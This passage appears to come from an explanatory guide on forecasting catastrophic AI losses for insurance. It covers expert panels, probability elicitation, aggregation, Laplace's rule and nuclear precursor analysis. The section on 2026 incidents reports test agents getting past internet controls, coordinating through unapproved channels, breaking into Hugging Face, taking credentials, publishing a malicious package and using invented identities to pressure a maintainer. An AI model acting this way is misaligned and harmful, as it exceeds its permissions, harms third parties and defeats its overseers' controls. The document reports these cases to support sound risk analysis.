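The institute describes the difference between slow and rapid progress as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Assuming rapid rather than slow progress raised the experts' forecast of cybercrime losses in 2031 by about half, from $46 billion to $70 billion. The same news about AI can change forecasts of ordinary losses and tail risks by very different amounts.

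The three rows should also fit together. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, and *w* were the probability of rapid progress, the overall probability of a catastrophe would be

*w* × (probability given rapid progress) + (1 − *w*) × (probability given slow progress).

With *w* at 24%, the formula gives 0.3% for 2030 and just under 2% for 2050, which match the middle row, and about 4% for 2100, a little below the panel's 5%. Medians don't have to satisfy the formula, and real progress could fall between the two futures, but it is a good check on an individual's forecasts. For example, a forecaster whose overall estimate equals her slow-progress estimate has given rapid progress no weight.

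Under the narrow rule, a forecaster can easily assume little or no progress without noticing, simply by picturing today's AI when she answers. Going by the panel's medians, this would cut the estimate for 2030 by almost three quarters, from 0.3% to 0.08%. Some forecasters had other reasons for a lower figure, such as expecting smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. But optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it gives governments and everyone else less time to adapt.

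*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed several new abilities, including a language model matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. That assumption is easier to check than "rapid progress" because someone can run the test.

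The underwriter might settle on this question: "Will a single incident that starts between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031, and that would not have happened without the output or action of an AI system, cause more than $100 billion of direct losses within a year, in 2026 dollars?" She would exclude lost wages and falls in share prices, name the body whose findings will decide the answer, and write separate versions for accidents and misuse. She would then ask the panel for the probability three times, once with no assumption about the pace of progress and once assuming each of the two paces. She would also ask how likely each pace is.

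### The MIT Delphi study

The survey by Saeri and colleagues produced much higher numbers. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and revise. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts finished all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks.

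The experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. They did this once assuming "business as usual", with no new AI-specific precautions, and once assuming that companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With pragmatic efforts, five stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

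| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The top figure is about 70 times the LEAP experts' 0.3% for almost the same period. Most of the reasons to expect a gap come from how the studies were designed. A catastrophe in LEAP kills about 800 million people, while for Saeri and colleagues a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or a harm that nobody can count is enough. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy as examples of harms that can't be counted. The list of risks also includes environmental damage and inequality, which can cost $100 billion over five years without any single event.

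The published figures are also means, whereas LEAP's are medians, and a few people who are much more worried than the rest can pull a mean well above the median. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most sharply about the probability of catastrophe. They also acknowledge that their panelists were AI risk specialists without a record of accurate forecasting, that some had nominated themselves, and that people may be especially worried about their own field. These features of the panel would also tend to raise the numbers. Nobody has measured how much each difference contributes, so we can't conclude from comparing the two panels that LEAP's experts are too cautious or that Saeri's are too alarmed.

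Adding up the 24 risks would also be a mistake, because they overlap a great deal. A terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon, for example, belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. With complete overlap, it would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the panel for the joint probability, and they warn against reading their results as a forecast that some catastrophe is likely.

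An early version of the question set the threshold for a catastrophe at a loss of $10 billion. Pilot tests showed that some of the risks already did more damage than that in a year, so the question would have been about the present. They raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of the level below it at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits nowhere on the scale.

### A panel of language models

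The Forecasting Research Institute launched its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* in September 2026 and runs it weekly. Four language models each search the web, choose what to read, and submit probabilities with a short rationale and their key sources. The headline forecast is the median of the four models' forecasts. For the launch, the institute picked GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 by their scores on an index of AI capability, allowing one per model family.

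On 10 September, they gave these probabilities of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity.

| By the end of | AI as the proximate cause | Any cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

For 2030, the models are fairly close to the LEAP experts' 0.3%. For 2050, their AI figure is 6%, three times the experts' 2%. The models' 2050 forecasts also differ from one another, with Opus 5 giving 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra giving 7.5%. Harford reports a later reading of less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The drop from 6% to below 5% could reflect news, a change in the models or noise, and dashboard users shouldn't read much into changes of that size.

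The first two rows show why it is risky to convert a forecast for one period into a forecast for another. The 0.47% forecast covers a little over four years, to the end of 2030, and averages about 0.11% a year, 11 times the models' figure for the first 12 months. The forecasts evidently imply that the danger will grow. An underwriter who took next year's risk from the 2030 forecast would therefore charge far too much. The narrow rule encourages the opposite mistake of extending the 12-month figure to 2030, which would lead the underwriter to charge far too little.

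AIRO is also useful for testing assumptions, because models can answer hundreds of related questions, which would tire a human panel. Each model predicted the best AI system's score on the capability index six months later, then assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own prediction, meaning somewhat faster progress than it expected. Under that assumption, the ensemble's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. This is much less than the twelvefold difference in LEAP, as one would expect, because half a year of slightly faster progress is a far smaller change than the one between an assistant and a system that outdoes the best humans.

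Language models have come close to superforecasters on ordinary questions, but AIRO may not be a second, independent panel. All four models come from OpenAI or Anthropic and probably learned from much of the same text. They can also find human panels' published forecasts during their research, so their agreement with LEAP on 2030 may partly reflect those forecasts.

### Asking for very small probabilities

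People rarely have to distinguish a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000. On a scale from 0% to 100%, both look like zero, and anyone who answers in whole percentages must choose between 0% and 1%. A forecaster who believes the chance is one in 10,000 then either gives the event a 0% chance or overstates its probability a hundredfold.

One remedy is to ask for odds, such as 1 in 10,000. Small probabilities then get as much room on the page as large ones, and it is easier to notice a mistaken 1 in 1,000 than a mistaken 0.1% when the intended answer is 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. Another remedy is to print comparison risks next to the question. Coin tosses work well because everyone agrees on the probabilities. Seven heads in a row has a 1 in 128 chance, ten heads 1 in 1,024, and 20 heads about 1 in a million.

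Changing how a question is asked can change the answers enormously. In their work on the 2022 tournament, Karger and colleagues surveyed college graduates about the probability of human extinction in two formats. Respondents who saw examples of very unlikely events and answered in "1 in X" odds gave a median hundreds of thousands of times lower than those who answered in percentages. Neither median probably measures a settled opinion, since most respondents had presumably never thought about the probability before and let the format guide their answers.

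Comparison risks also anchor people's estimates. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many Americans die each year from various causes. They told some people that motor accidents killed 50,000 and others that electrocution killed 1,000. Those who heard the higher number gave higher estimates for the other causes. A form whose examples are all one-in-a-million events will pull answers down, so the examples should cover the full range of probabilities a reasonable person might choose.

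The number of categories also affects the probabilities people give. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people lean towards giving each category an equal share, so splitting an outcome into more categories raises the total probability they assign to it. Someone with no opinion who spreads 100 points evenly over five levels of harm gives 20 to catastrophe. This tendency may have raised the MIT study's results somewhat, although its experts had three rounds to reconsider.

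Asking about increasing levels of severity replaces one tiny probability with several larger ones. The underwriter could ask for the chance that some AI incident in the next five years costs more than $1 billion, then the chance that its cost exceeds $10 billion given that it exceeds $1 billion, and so on.

| Step | Forecaster's answer | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Some incident costs over $1 billion | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
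| If so, one costs over $10 billion | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 |
| If so, one costs over $100 billion | 1 in 20 | 1 in 400 |

The last column lists exceedance probabilities, which cannot rise as the harm increases. Forecasters who answer each threshold separately sometimes break that rule, and the organiser can spot the mistake at once. Errors can also compound along the ladder, so a forecaster who is slightly too high or too low at every step will be far off at the end. It therefore makes sense to ask for the final probability directly as well, in odds, and let the forecaster reconcile the two answers.

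### Combining forecasts that differ a hundredfold

Suppose ten people answer the underwriter's question for a single year. Eight say 0.1% and two say 10%. She needs one number to multiply by $100 billion, and three common methods of combining the estimates give very different results.

| Method | Combined probability | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | $100 million |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.26% | $260 million |
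| Mean | 2.08% | $2.08 billion |

The mean is (8 × 0.1% + 2 × 10%) ÷ 10. For the geometric mean of odds, she turns each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the ten odds together, takes the tenth root and turns the result back into a probability:

(0.001001⁸ × 0.1111²)^(1/10) = 0.00257, or 0.26%.

The median protects her against mistakes. If one of the two worried forecasters misplaced a decimal point or wanted attention, the result wouldn't change. But it also wouldn't change if both raised their estimates from 10% to 90% after finding a flaw in every bank's software. The median leaves out unusual estimates, just as the best single guess about next year's losses leaves out unusual losses.

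If the underwriter thinks each forecaster is equally likely to have the right number, then averaging their numbers follows from the rules of probability. Using the mean also keeps expected losses consistent, since the average of the ten expected losses is the expected loss at the average probability. But two of the forecasters account for 96% of the 2.08% mean. If she has reason to think they are less reliable than the other eight, she should give them less weight, and the result will fall almost in proportion to their weight.

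The geometric mean of odds compares forecasts by their ratios, so moving from 0.1% to 1% counts for about as much as moving from 1% to 10%. If everyone on the panel learns something that doubles their odds, the combined odds double too, so combining the forecasts before or after the news gives the same result. The arithmetic mean does not have this property. However, the geometric mean is sensitive to forecasts near zero. If one of the eight cautious forecasters changed her answer from 0.1% to one in a billion, the combined figure would drop from 0.26% to 0.06%, while the arithmetic mean would hardly move. A forecaster who gives zero to any event without a precedent would make the combined figure zero, whatever the other nine answered.

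The mean is the natural starting point for an insurance price, which depends on the expected loss, once the underwriter has talked to the two experts who said 10% and corrected any plain errors. The median is better for describing what experts typically think. In either case she should publish all ten answers, because neither the median of 0.1% nor the mean of 2.08% shows that the panel is split into two camps.

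When forecasters roughly agree, choosing the mean or the median makes little difference. AIRO's four forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5% to 7.5%, with a median of 6%. The median of four numbers is normally the average of the middle two, so those two must add up to 12%, and the mean of all four is 5.25%.

Some critics doubt that combining forecasts helps much. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that estimates of existential risk from AI, unlike most other numerical forecasts that policymakers see, do not come from any validated model or method, and that the numbers lend false authority to vague intuitions. One of its two authors advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable, so the complaint is limited to this kind of question. The complaint seems fair when applied to a bare number, but it has less force against a panel that records its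 reasons, because readers can then see and dispute the intuitions behind the number.

### Why sceptical and concerned forecasters disagree

The most thorough attempt to find those reasons was an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which opponents worked together to find out exactly what they disagreed about. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were sceptical about the danger from AI and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

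The participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had paid more attention to AI risk since the release of GPT-4.

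Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years do not seem to explain most of it either. The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

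That is a small step, but single questions can still matter to individuals. Suppose a concerned participant starts at 25% and sees a 20% chance of an outcome that would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and would otherwise raise it to 29.7%. At least half of each group had a question about as informative as this. For the concerned participants, the most informative questions were about how research on controlling AI would go, while for the sceptics they were about lethal technologies or real cases of AI systems seeking power.

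The two groups also gave similar chances that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond that, how often it would develop goals that threaten people, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

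Much of the gap therefore depends on the date and the threshold. The two groups had differed by a factor of more than 160 on one question. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about the next thousand years, and counted a halving of the population or a severe fall in well-being as well as extinction. The medians were then 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. Several sceptics also said they found the risk worryingly high, and one thought the right policy would be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%.

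The remaining differences came from each group's starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which is close to the narrow rule, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species when more intelligent ones arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans came.

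Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary debated what this meant. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a long argument, whereas a sceptic can simply point to the record, so the preference for theory may come from the position rather than the people who hold it. Another accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong anyway, and that failing to persuade a group of proven forecasters is a bad sign. That reply is a reasonable case for starting with a low probability, but it is less useful for choosing between 0.12% and 2%, which are both low.

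The concerned group also starts from a kind of base rate, taken from extinctions instead of recent history. According to one of those readers, both groups agreed on an important part of the concerned group's case, that base rates are harder to use for an unprecedented event when nobody knows which past cases to compare it with. A panel organiser can at least ask forecasters to write down the past cases they had in mind next to their probability.

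## Estimating from few or no past events

A panel's answers are easier to judge alongside an estimate from the incident record. The underwriter's hypothetical record has 20 incidents in five years, none of which cost more than $1 billion. Dividing zero events by five years gives a rate of zero, which she has no good reason to believe. Standard statistical methods can produce a more useful estimate from the same data.

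### What five quiet years support

The oldest method is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event happened in *S* of *T* trials, the rule gives a chance of (*S* + 1)/(*T* + 2) that it happens in the next trial. If no loss above $1 billion has occurred in five years, the rule gives a chance of 1/7, or 14%, that one occurs next year.

To derive this, let *p* be the unknown chance of such a loss in any one year, and assume that before seeing the record every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of five quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵, so the forecaster weights each value of *p* by that amount. The average of *p* under these weights is

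∫ *p*(1 − *p*)⁵ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)⁵ d*p* = (1/42) ÷ (1/6) = 1/7,

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, explain that this amounts to adding one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event to the record.

The Jeffreys estimate is for the rate of events instead of the chance of one in a given year. It assumes that events occur at random at a steady average rate λ, so the number in any period follows a Poisson distribution. Before any data are counted, it weights each possible rate in proportion to 1/√λ, which has the same effect as adding half an event to the observed count. With no events in five years, the estimate is (0 + ½)/5 = 0.1 events a year, or one a decade.

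A forecaster can also ask how high the rate could be before five years without an event became surprising. At a rate of λ events a year, the chance of no events in five years is e^(−5λ). Setting this equal to 5% gives λ = ln 20 ÷ 5, or about 0.6 a year, which is the 95% upper bound on the rate rather than a best guess.

| Method | No events in 5 years | No events in 50 years | 20 events in 5 years |
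|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, chance next year | 14% | 1.9% | does not apply |
| Jeffreys estimate, events a year | 0.1 | 0.01 | 4.1 |
| 95% upper bound, events a year | 0.6 | 0.06 | 5.8 |

The methods measure somewhat different things, but their figures differ so much mainly because, with no recorded events, the result depends heavily on the starting assumption. The Jeffreys estimate adds half an imaginary event to the count. This hardly matters for the 20 ordinary incidents, where the ceiling is less than one and a half times the estimate. With zero events, the added half-event is the whole numerator. More years without an event lower the figures, but the ceiling remains six times the Jeffreys estimate.

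All of the figures are above zero because a low rate would very often produce the same record of no events, as with the flood in the house. A forecaster could reach zero only by being certain in advance that the event was impossible.

When the record is a stretch of time instead of a set of trials, Laplace's rule gives different answers depending on how that time is divided into trials. Suppose the underwriter wants the chance of at least one loss above $1 billion during her five-year policy. If she treats the past five loss-free years as a single trial, the rule gives 33%. With one trial per year it gives 45%, and with one per month 50%. Sevilla and Erdil call this absurd, since nothing about the world depends on how she divides the time. They recommend putting the chance of no events in the next *t* years, after *T* years without one, at 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). The chance of an event is then 1/6,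 or 17%, for next year and 50% for the five-year policy.

That fixes the problem of how time is sliced, but not the rule's starting assumption. According to *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, the rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events because it gives them a 50% chance in the first period. The rule also doesn't account for how severe the event is. The underwriter's record contains no loss above $100 billion either, and none above $100 trillion, so the rule gives all three a 14% chance next year. A 14% chance of a loss above $100 billion would mean an expected loss of at least $14 billion a year.

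Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, point out that under Laplace's rule the probability that an unbroken run will continue forever is zero, however long it has lasted. A forecaster who uses the rule is therefore certain that every disaster she applies it to will happen eventually. After five years without the event, the rule gives a probability of 1/7 for next year. If she instead starts with an even chance that the event is impossible, and applies Laplace's assumption only if it is possible, the same five years of data give 1/49, or about 2%. The sevenfold difference comes entirely from what she believed before seeing the data.

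### Choosing a reference class

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends taking the starting probability from similar past cases or from common sense. But AI belongs to many reference classes, or groups of similar cases. The table uses invented numbers to show what the underwriter might find in four of them.

| Reference class | Losses above $1 billion | Rate for the class | AI's share | Yearly rate for AI |
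|---|---|---|---|---|
| All new technologies | 5 in 1,000 technology-years | 0.005 per technology | one technology | 0.5% |
| Software failures | 4 in 20 years | 0.2 | 5% of critical software | 1% |
| Industrial accidents | 30 in 30 years | 1 | 2% of plants | 2% |
| Attacks on computer networks | 6 in 10 years | 0.6 | 10% of attacks | 6% |

The highest rate is 12 times the lowest. The class of all technologies has the most data, but she can learn little about AI from bicycles and zips. AI is software, and a fault in one popular program can stop work at thousands of companies, but ordinary software doesn't search for ways around obstacles. Industrial accidents have long and careful records, but most accidents affect only one site. Attacks are the natural class for misuse because they involve an opponent who adapts.

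Accidents and misuse need separate estimates, so she could take the accident estimate from the software row and the misuse estimate from the attack row, then add them to get 7% a year.

Her five years without an event then change the estimate only a little. If the starting chance is 1 in *k*, a simple extension of Laplace's rule puts the chance after *n* years without an event at 1/(*k* + *n*). A starting estimate of 2%, or 1 in 50, falls to 1 in 55, or 1.8%. One of 6%, about 1 in 17, falls to 1 in 22, or 4.5%. Laplace's starting estimate falls much further, from 1 in 2 to 1 in 7. Unless she starts with a very high estimate, her choice of reference class matters far more than the years without an event.

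In public arguments, people often choose the reference class to suit the conclusion. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* describes optimists who compare AI with nuclear power, the population explosion, hackers and the Y2K bug, all of which inspired predictions of doom that didn't come true because people adapted. These cases are some evidence against extinction, but they don't reassure an insurer about smaller disasters, because nuclear power did produce Chernobyl. A list of past threats to humanity's survival also can't include one that succeeded, because no one would be alive to compile it. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) discuss this bias, called "anthropic shadow", in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. It doesn't affect the record of billion-dollar losses, because those leave many people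 alive to report them.

People who use the same method can still reach very different estimates. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about existential hazards. In one case, two groups used the same simple model to estimate the risk that laboratory work on influenza would start a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. The underwriter should therefore publish her counts and her reasons for including each case along with the final rate.

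### Counting by exposure

Years are a poor unit for measuring the record when use is growing. Suppose AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step) worked 1 million hours in the first year of a five-year record, and the annual total doubled every year. The record would cover 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 million agent-hours. The next year would add 32 million, more than the previous five years combined.

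| Estimate for next year | Counting years | Counting agent-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule | 17% | 51% |
| Jeffreys estimate | 0.1 events | 0.52 events |
| 95% upper bound | 0.6 events | 3.1 events |

Every row assumes that an hour of use will be as dangerous next year as it was in the first year. That may be too pessimistic, because companies learn from early faults, or too optimistic, because they move on to riskier work. The 51% also depends on Laplace's high starting estimate. The narrow rule would have the forecaster assume that next year will be like the past five, which passed without an event.

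The best unit of exposure is the one the risk depends on. An agent adds much more risk in an hour with access to a company's live network than in an hour spent summarising letters. For misuse, counting attempted attacks or people with access to a capable model may work better than counting agent-hours.

Few records of AI incidents include how much the agents were used. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, and 25 of them involved both deception and going beyond the task. Without the number of hours that agents worked, nobody can turn the 44 cases into a rate. The Los Angeles Times reports a sharp rise in loss-of-control incidents in 2026, but more use or a more careful search could produce a rise even if agents behaved as before.

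Past exposure may also be weak evidence about new systems. If only the latest year's agents were capable enough to cause a loss above $1 billion, the relevant record shrinks from 31 million hours to 16 million, and the upper bound for next year doubles to about six events. If next year's agents can do things that no earlier agents could, almost none of the record may be relevant.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave models open internet access during hacking tests because it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier generations. In its *Incident Report* on what followed in July 2026, AISI acknowledges that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

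### How nuclear regulators use near misses

A near miss is an event that progressed partway to a severe harm and then stopped. A forecaster who counts only severe harms treats a year with an alarming near miss the same as a year without one. Under Laplace's rule, a sixth year without a loss above $1 billion lowers the estimate from 1/7 to 1/8, even if a near miss occurred that year. Beard and colleagues cite Gordon Woo's argument that risk modellers should sometimes also analyse near misses, because the historical record tends to underrepresent very rare events.

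The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this since 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. It calls a near miss a precursor, and the severe harm is damage to the reactor core. In outline,

yearly rate of severe harm = precursors per year × average chance that a precursor goes on to severe harm.

Analysts estimate the chance of core damage with an event tree, a diagram that starts with something that went wrong and branches on whether each safety system works. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply. If the backup generators fail one time in 1,000, and the staff then fail to restore power in time one time in 100, the chance of core damage is 1 in 100,000. If plants across the country lost outside power five times a year, these losses would add 1 in 20,000 to the yearly chance of core damage somewhere in the country.

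*Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes the programme's first study, which examined about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. From these the programme estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. For 1980 and 1981 it found another 58 precursors but estimated only 0.16 cases per 1,000 reactor-years, about a fourteenth of the earlier rate. The estimate fell because the precursors were less dangerous, not because they had become rarer. The analysts attributed this to more reliable systems, extra protection, and fewer linked failures.

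The commission now counts an event as a precursor if it raised the chance of core damage to at least one in a million, though the threshold is higher for some events. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) includes a July 2024 event at the South Texas plant. A reactor lost outside power and shut down, and its backup generators and emergency pumps started. Analysts estimated a 4 in a million chance that this event would have led to core damage.

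Hunter counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk, so a tally that weighted all 74 equally would greatly understate the importance of those two.

The programme relies on conditions that AI lacks. American plants must by law report events that degrade a safety function, inspectors work permanently on site, and Sattison describes compliance as virtually complete. The analysts also have decades of data on how often pumps and generators fail. Even so, Sattison warns against reading overall trends from the reports, because the selection rules and models changed often. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has urged AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

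### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents got stuck on very hard hacking puzzles and looked for the answers on other companies' systems. They got past controls meant to keep them off the internet, worked together through unapproved channels, and ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers. They took credentials and a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test data to a public page. They also gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

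No person wanted the attack, so it was an accident in the sense used here. Earlier precursors included an agent using an unapproved message board and cases of forbidden internet access, which an OpenAI team saw in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research for an independent review of only the events of 7 to 13 July. That review therefore did not cover the signs from May. OpenAI says it worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding in its own investigation.

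OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Anthropic's Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations in total. The prompt had told the models that they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected by mistake. In the most serious case, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious package to a public registry, and the package ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it about an hour later. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

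AISI found its own case on 28 July. It had run one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs (8.2%) an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. The worst was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, using invented identities to pressure the person who approved changes. That person refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

A forecaster could apply the regulators' formula by treating the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's three incidents and the AISI case as one year's five precursors. Nobody has measured the chance that any of them would have gone on to cost more than $1 billion. If it was 1 in 100 for the Hugging Face attack and 1 in 10,000 for each of the others, the yearly rate is 0.01 + 4 × 0.0001 = 0.0104, or about 1%, and the Hugging Face attack accounts for 96% of it. If the chance for that attack was 1 in 10 instead,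 the yearly rate is about 10%.

The formula therefore still requires guesswork, but most of it concerns one question about one event, which engineers and security researchers can debate using evidence. The count of five is also probably too low, since Anthropic found its incidents only because it looked for them.

### Why test runs don't give a deployment rate

The counts from the two reviews show that it would be misleading to read AISI's 8.2% as the chance that an AI agent misbehaves.

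| Review | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action on real systems | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |
| AISI, all models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |
| AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| AISI, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| AISI, five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

AISI's overall share is almost 2,000 times Anthropic's. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task appear impossible within the rules, although agents broke the rules in some correctly set-up runs too. Anthropic's figure pools a very large number of runs. Neither set of conditions resembles ordinary office use.

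AISI's 10 runs were not independent either. Most of the activity came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. An ordinary 95% interval for 10 of 122 runs is about 4% to 15%, but that calculation treats the runs as independent, so the true uncertainty is wider. The last row shows zero in 44 runs, but even if those runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be about 7%.

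OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during the same kind of test, and found that the rate could drop more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that surround its public product. The models and tests were different from AISI's, so dividing AISI's 8.2% by 100 does not give a deployment rate. But even a rate that low may not be reassuring, because at 0.082%, a million runs would produce about 820 with unsanctioned actions.

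However, test conditions are the actual conditions in which testing accidents happen, and the agents attacked Hugging Face, a real company, from within a test. An insurer that covers AI developers, or others whose systems the developers' agents could reach over the internet, should count testing as a separate exposure with its own rate rather than discard it as artificial.

### Safeguards or luck

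Two forecasters can agree on the facts of a near miss and draw opposite conclusions from it. One may think the safeguards worked, so the chance of severe harm is low and will probably stay low. The other may think luck prevented severe harm, and that the next incident could easily do more damage.

The 2026 incidents support both readings. In the AISI case, a reviewer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it in a sealed environment. People use both of these safeguards every day. But AISI judged that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

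The limited damage from the Hugging Face attack looks more like luck. The agents had broad control over parts of the company's systems, and they seem to have done little harm largely because they were looking for answers to a puzzle. OpenAI says its monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running on those tests. This is good evidence that a working safeguard exists, though it wasn't in place in July.

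The models in Anthropic's incidents behaved differently. The oldest realised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself otherwise. The newest, an internal research version, concluded that its target was real and stopped. This might mean newer models are safer, but Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

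A forecaster can estimate the risk by identifying the barrier that stopped the event and finding out how often it fails. If reviewers have faced 100 similar attempts and caught 99, a failure rate of about 1% is a usable estimate. If they have faced one and caught it, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 3 chance that the next attempt gets through, mostly because one success is so little evidence.

Near misses also lead people to change the systems that produced them. After Three Mile Island, regulators ordered many changes to plants, and the estimated rate of core damage fell sharply. OpenAI now requires monitoring for tests of its strongest models, and AISI is restricting internet access. A forecaster who uses the incidents of July 2026 to estimate the risk for 2027 has to lower the chance per run to account for these safeguards and raise it to account for the next models' new capabilities.

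## Estimating large losses from smaller ones

The counting methods treat the underwriter's record as five years in which nothing terrible happened, and don't use the sizes of its 20 losses, which all lie between $10 million and $1 billion. If losses above $100 million are a tenth as common as losses above $10 million, she might guess that losses above $1 billion are a tenth as common as those above $100 million, and so on up to $100 billion. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a data set, provides a method for this kind of extrapolation. Engineers use it to decide how high to build a sea wall, since the worst flood on record is probably not the worst possible.

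### How to fit a tail

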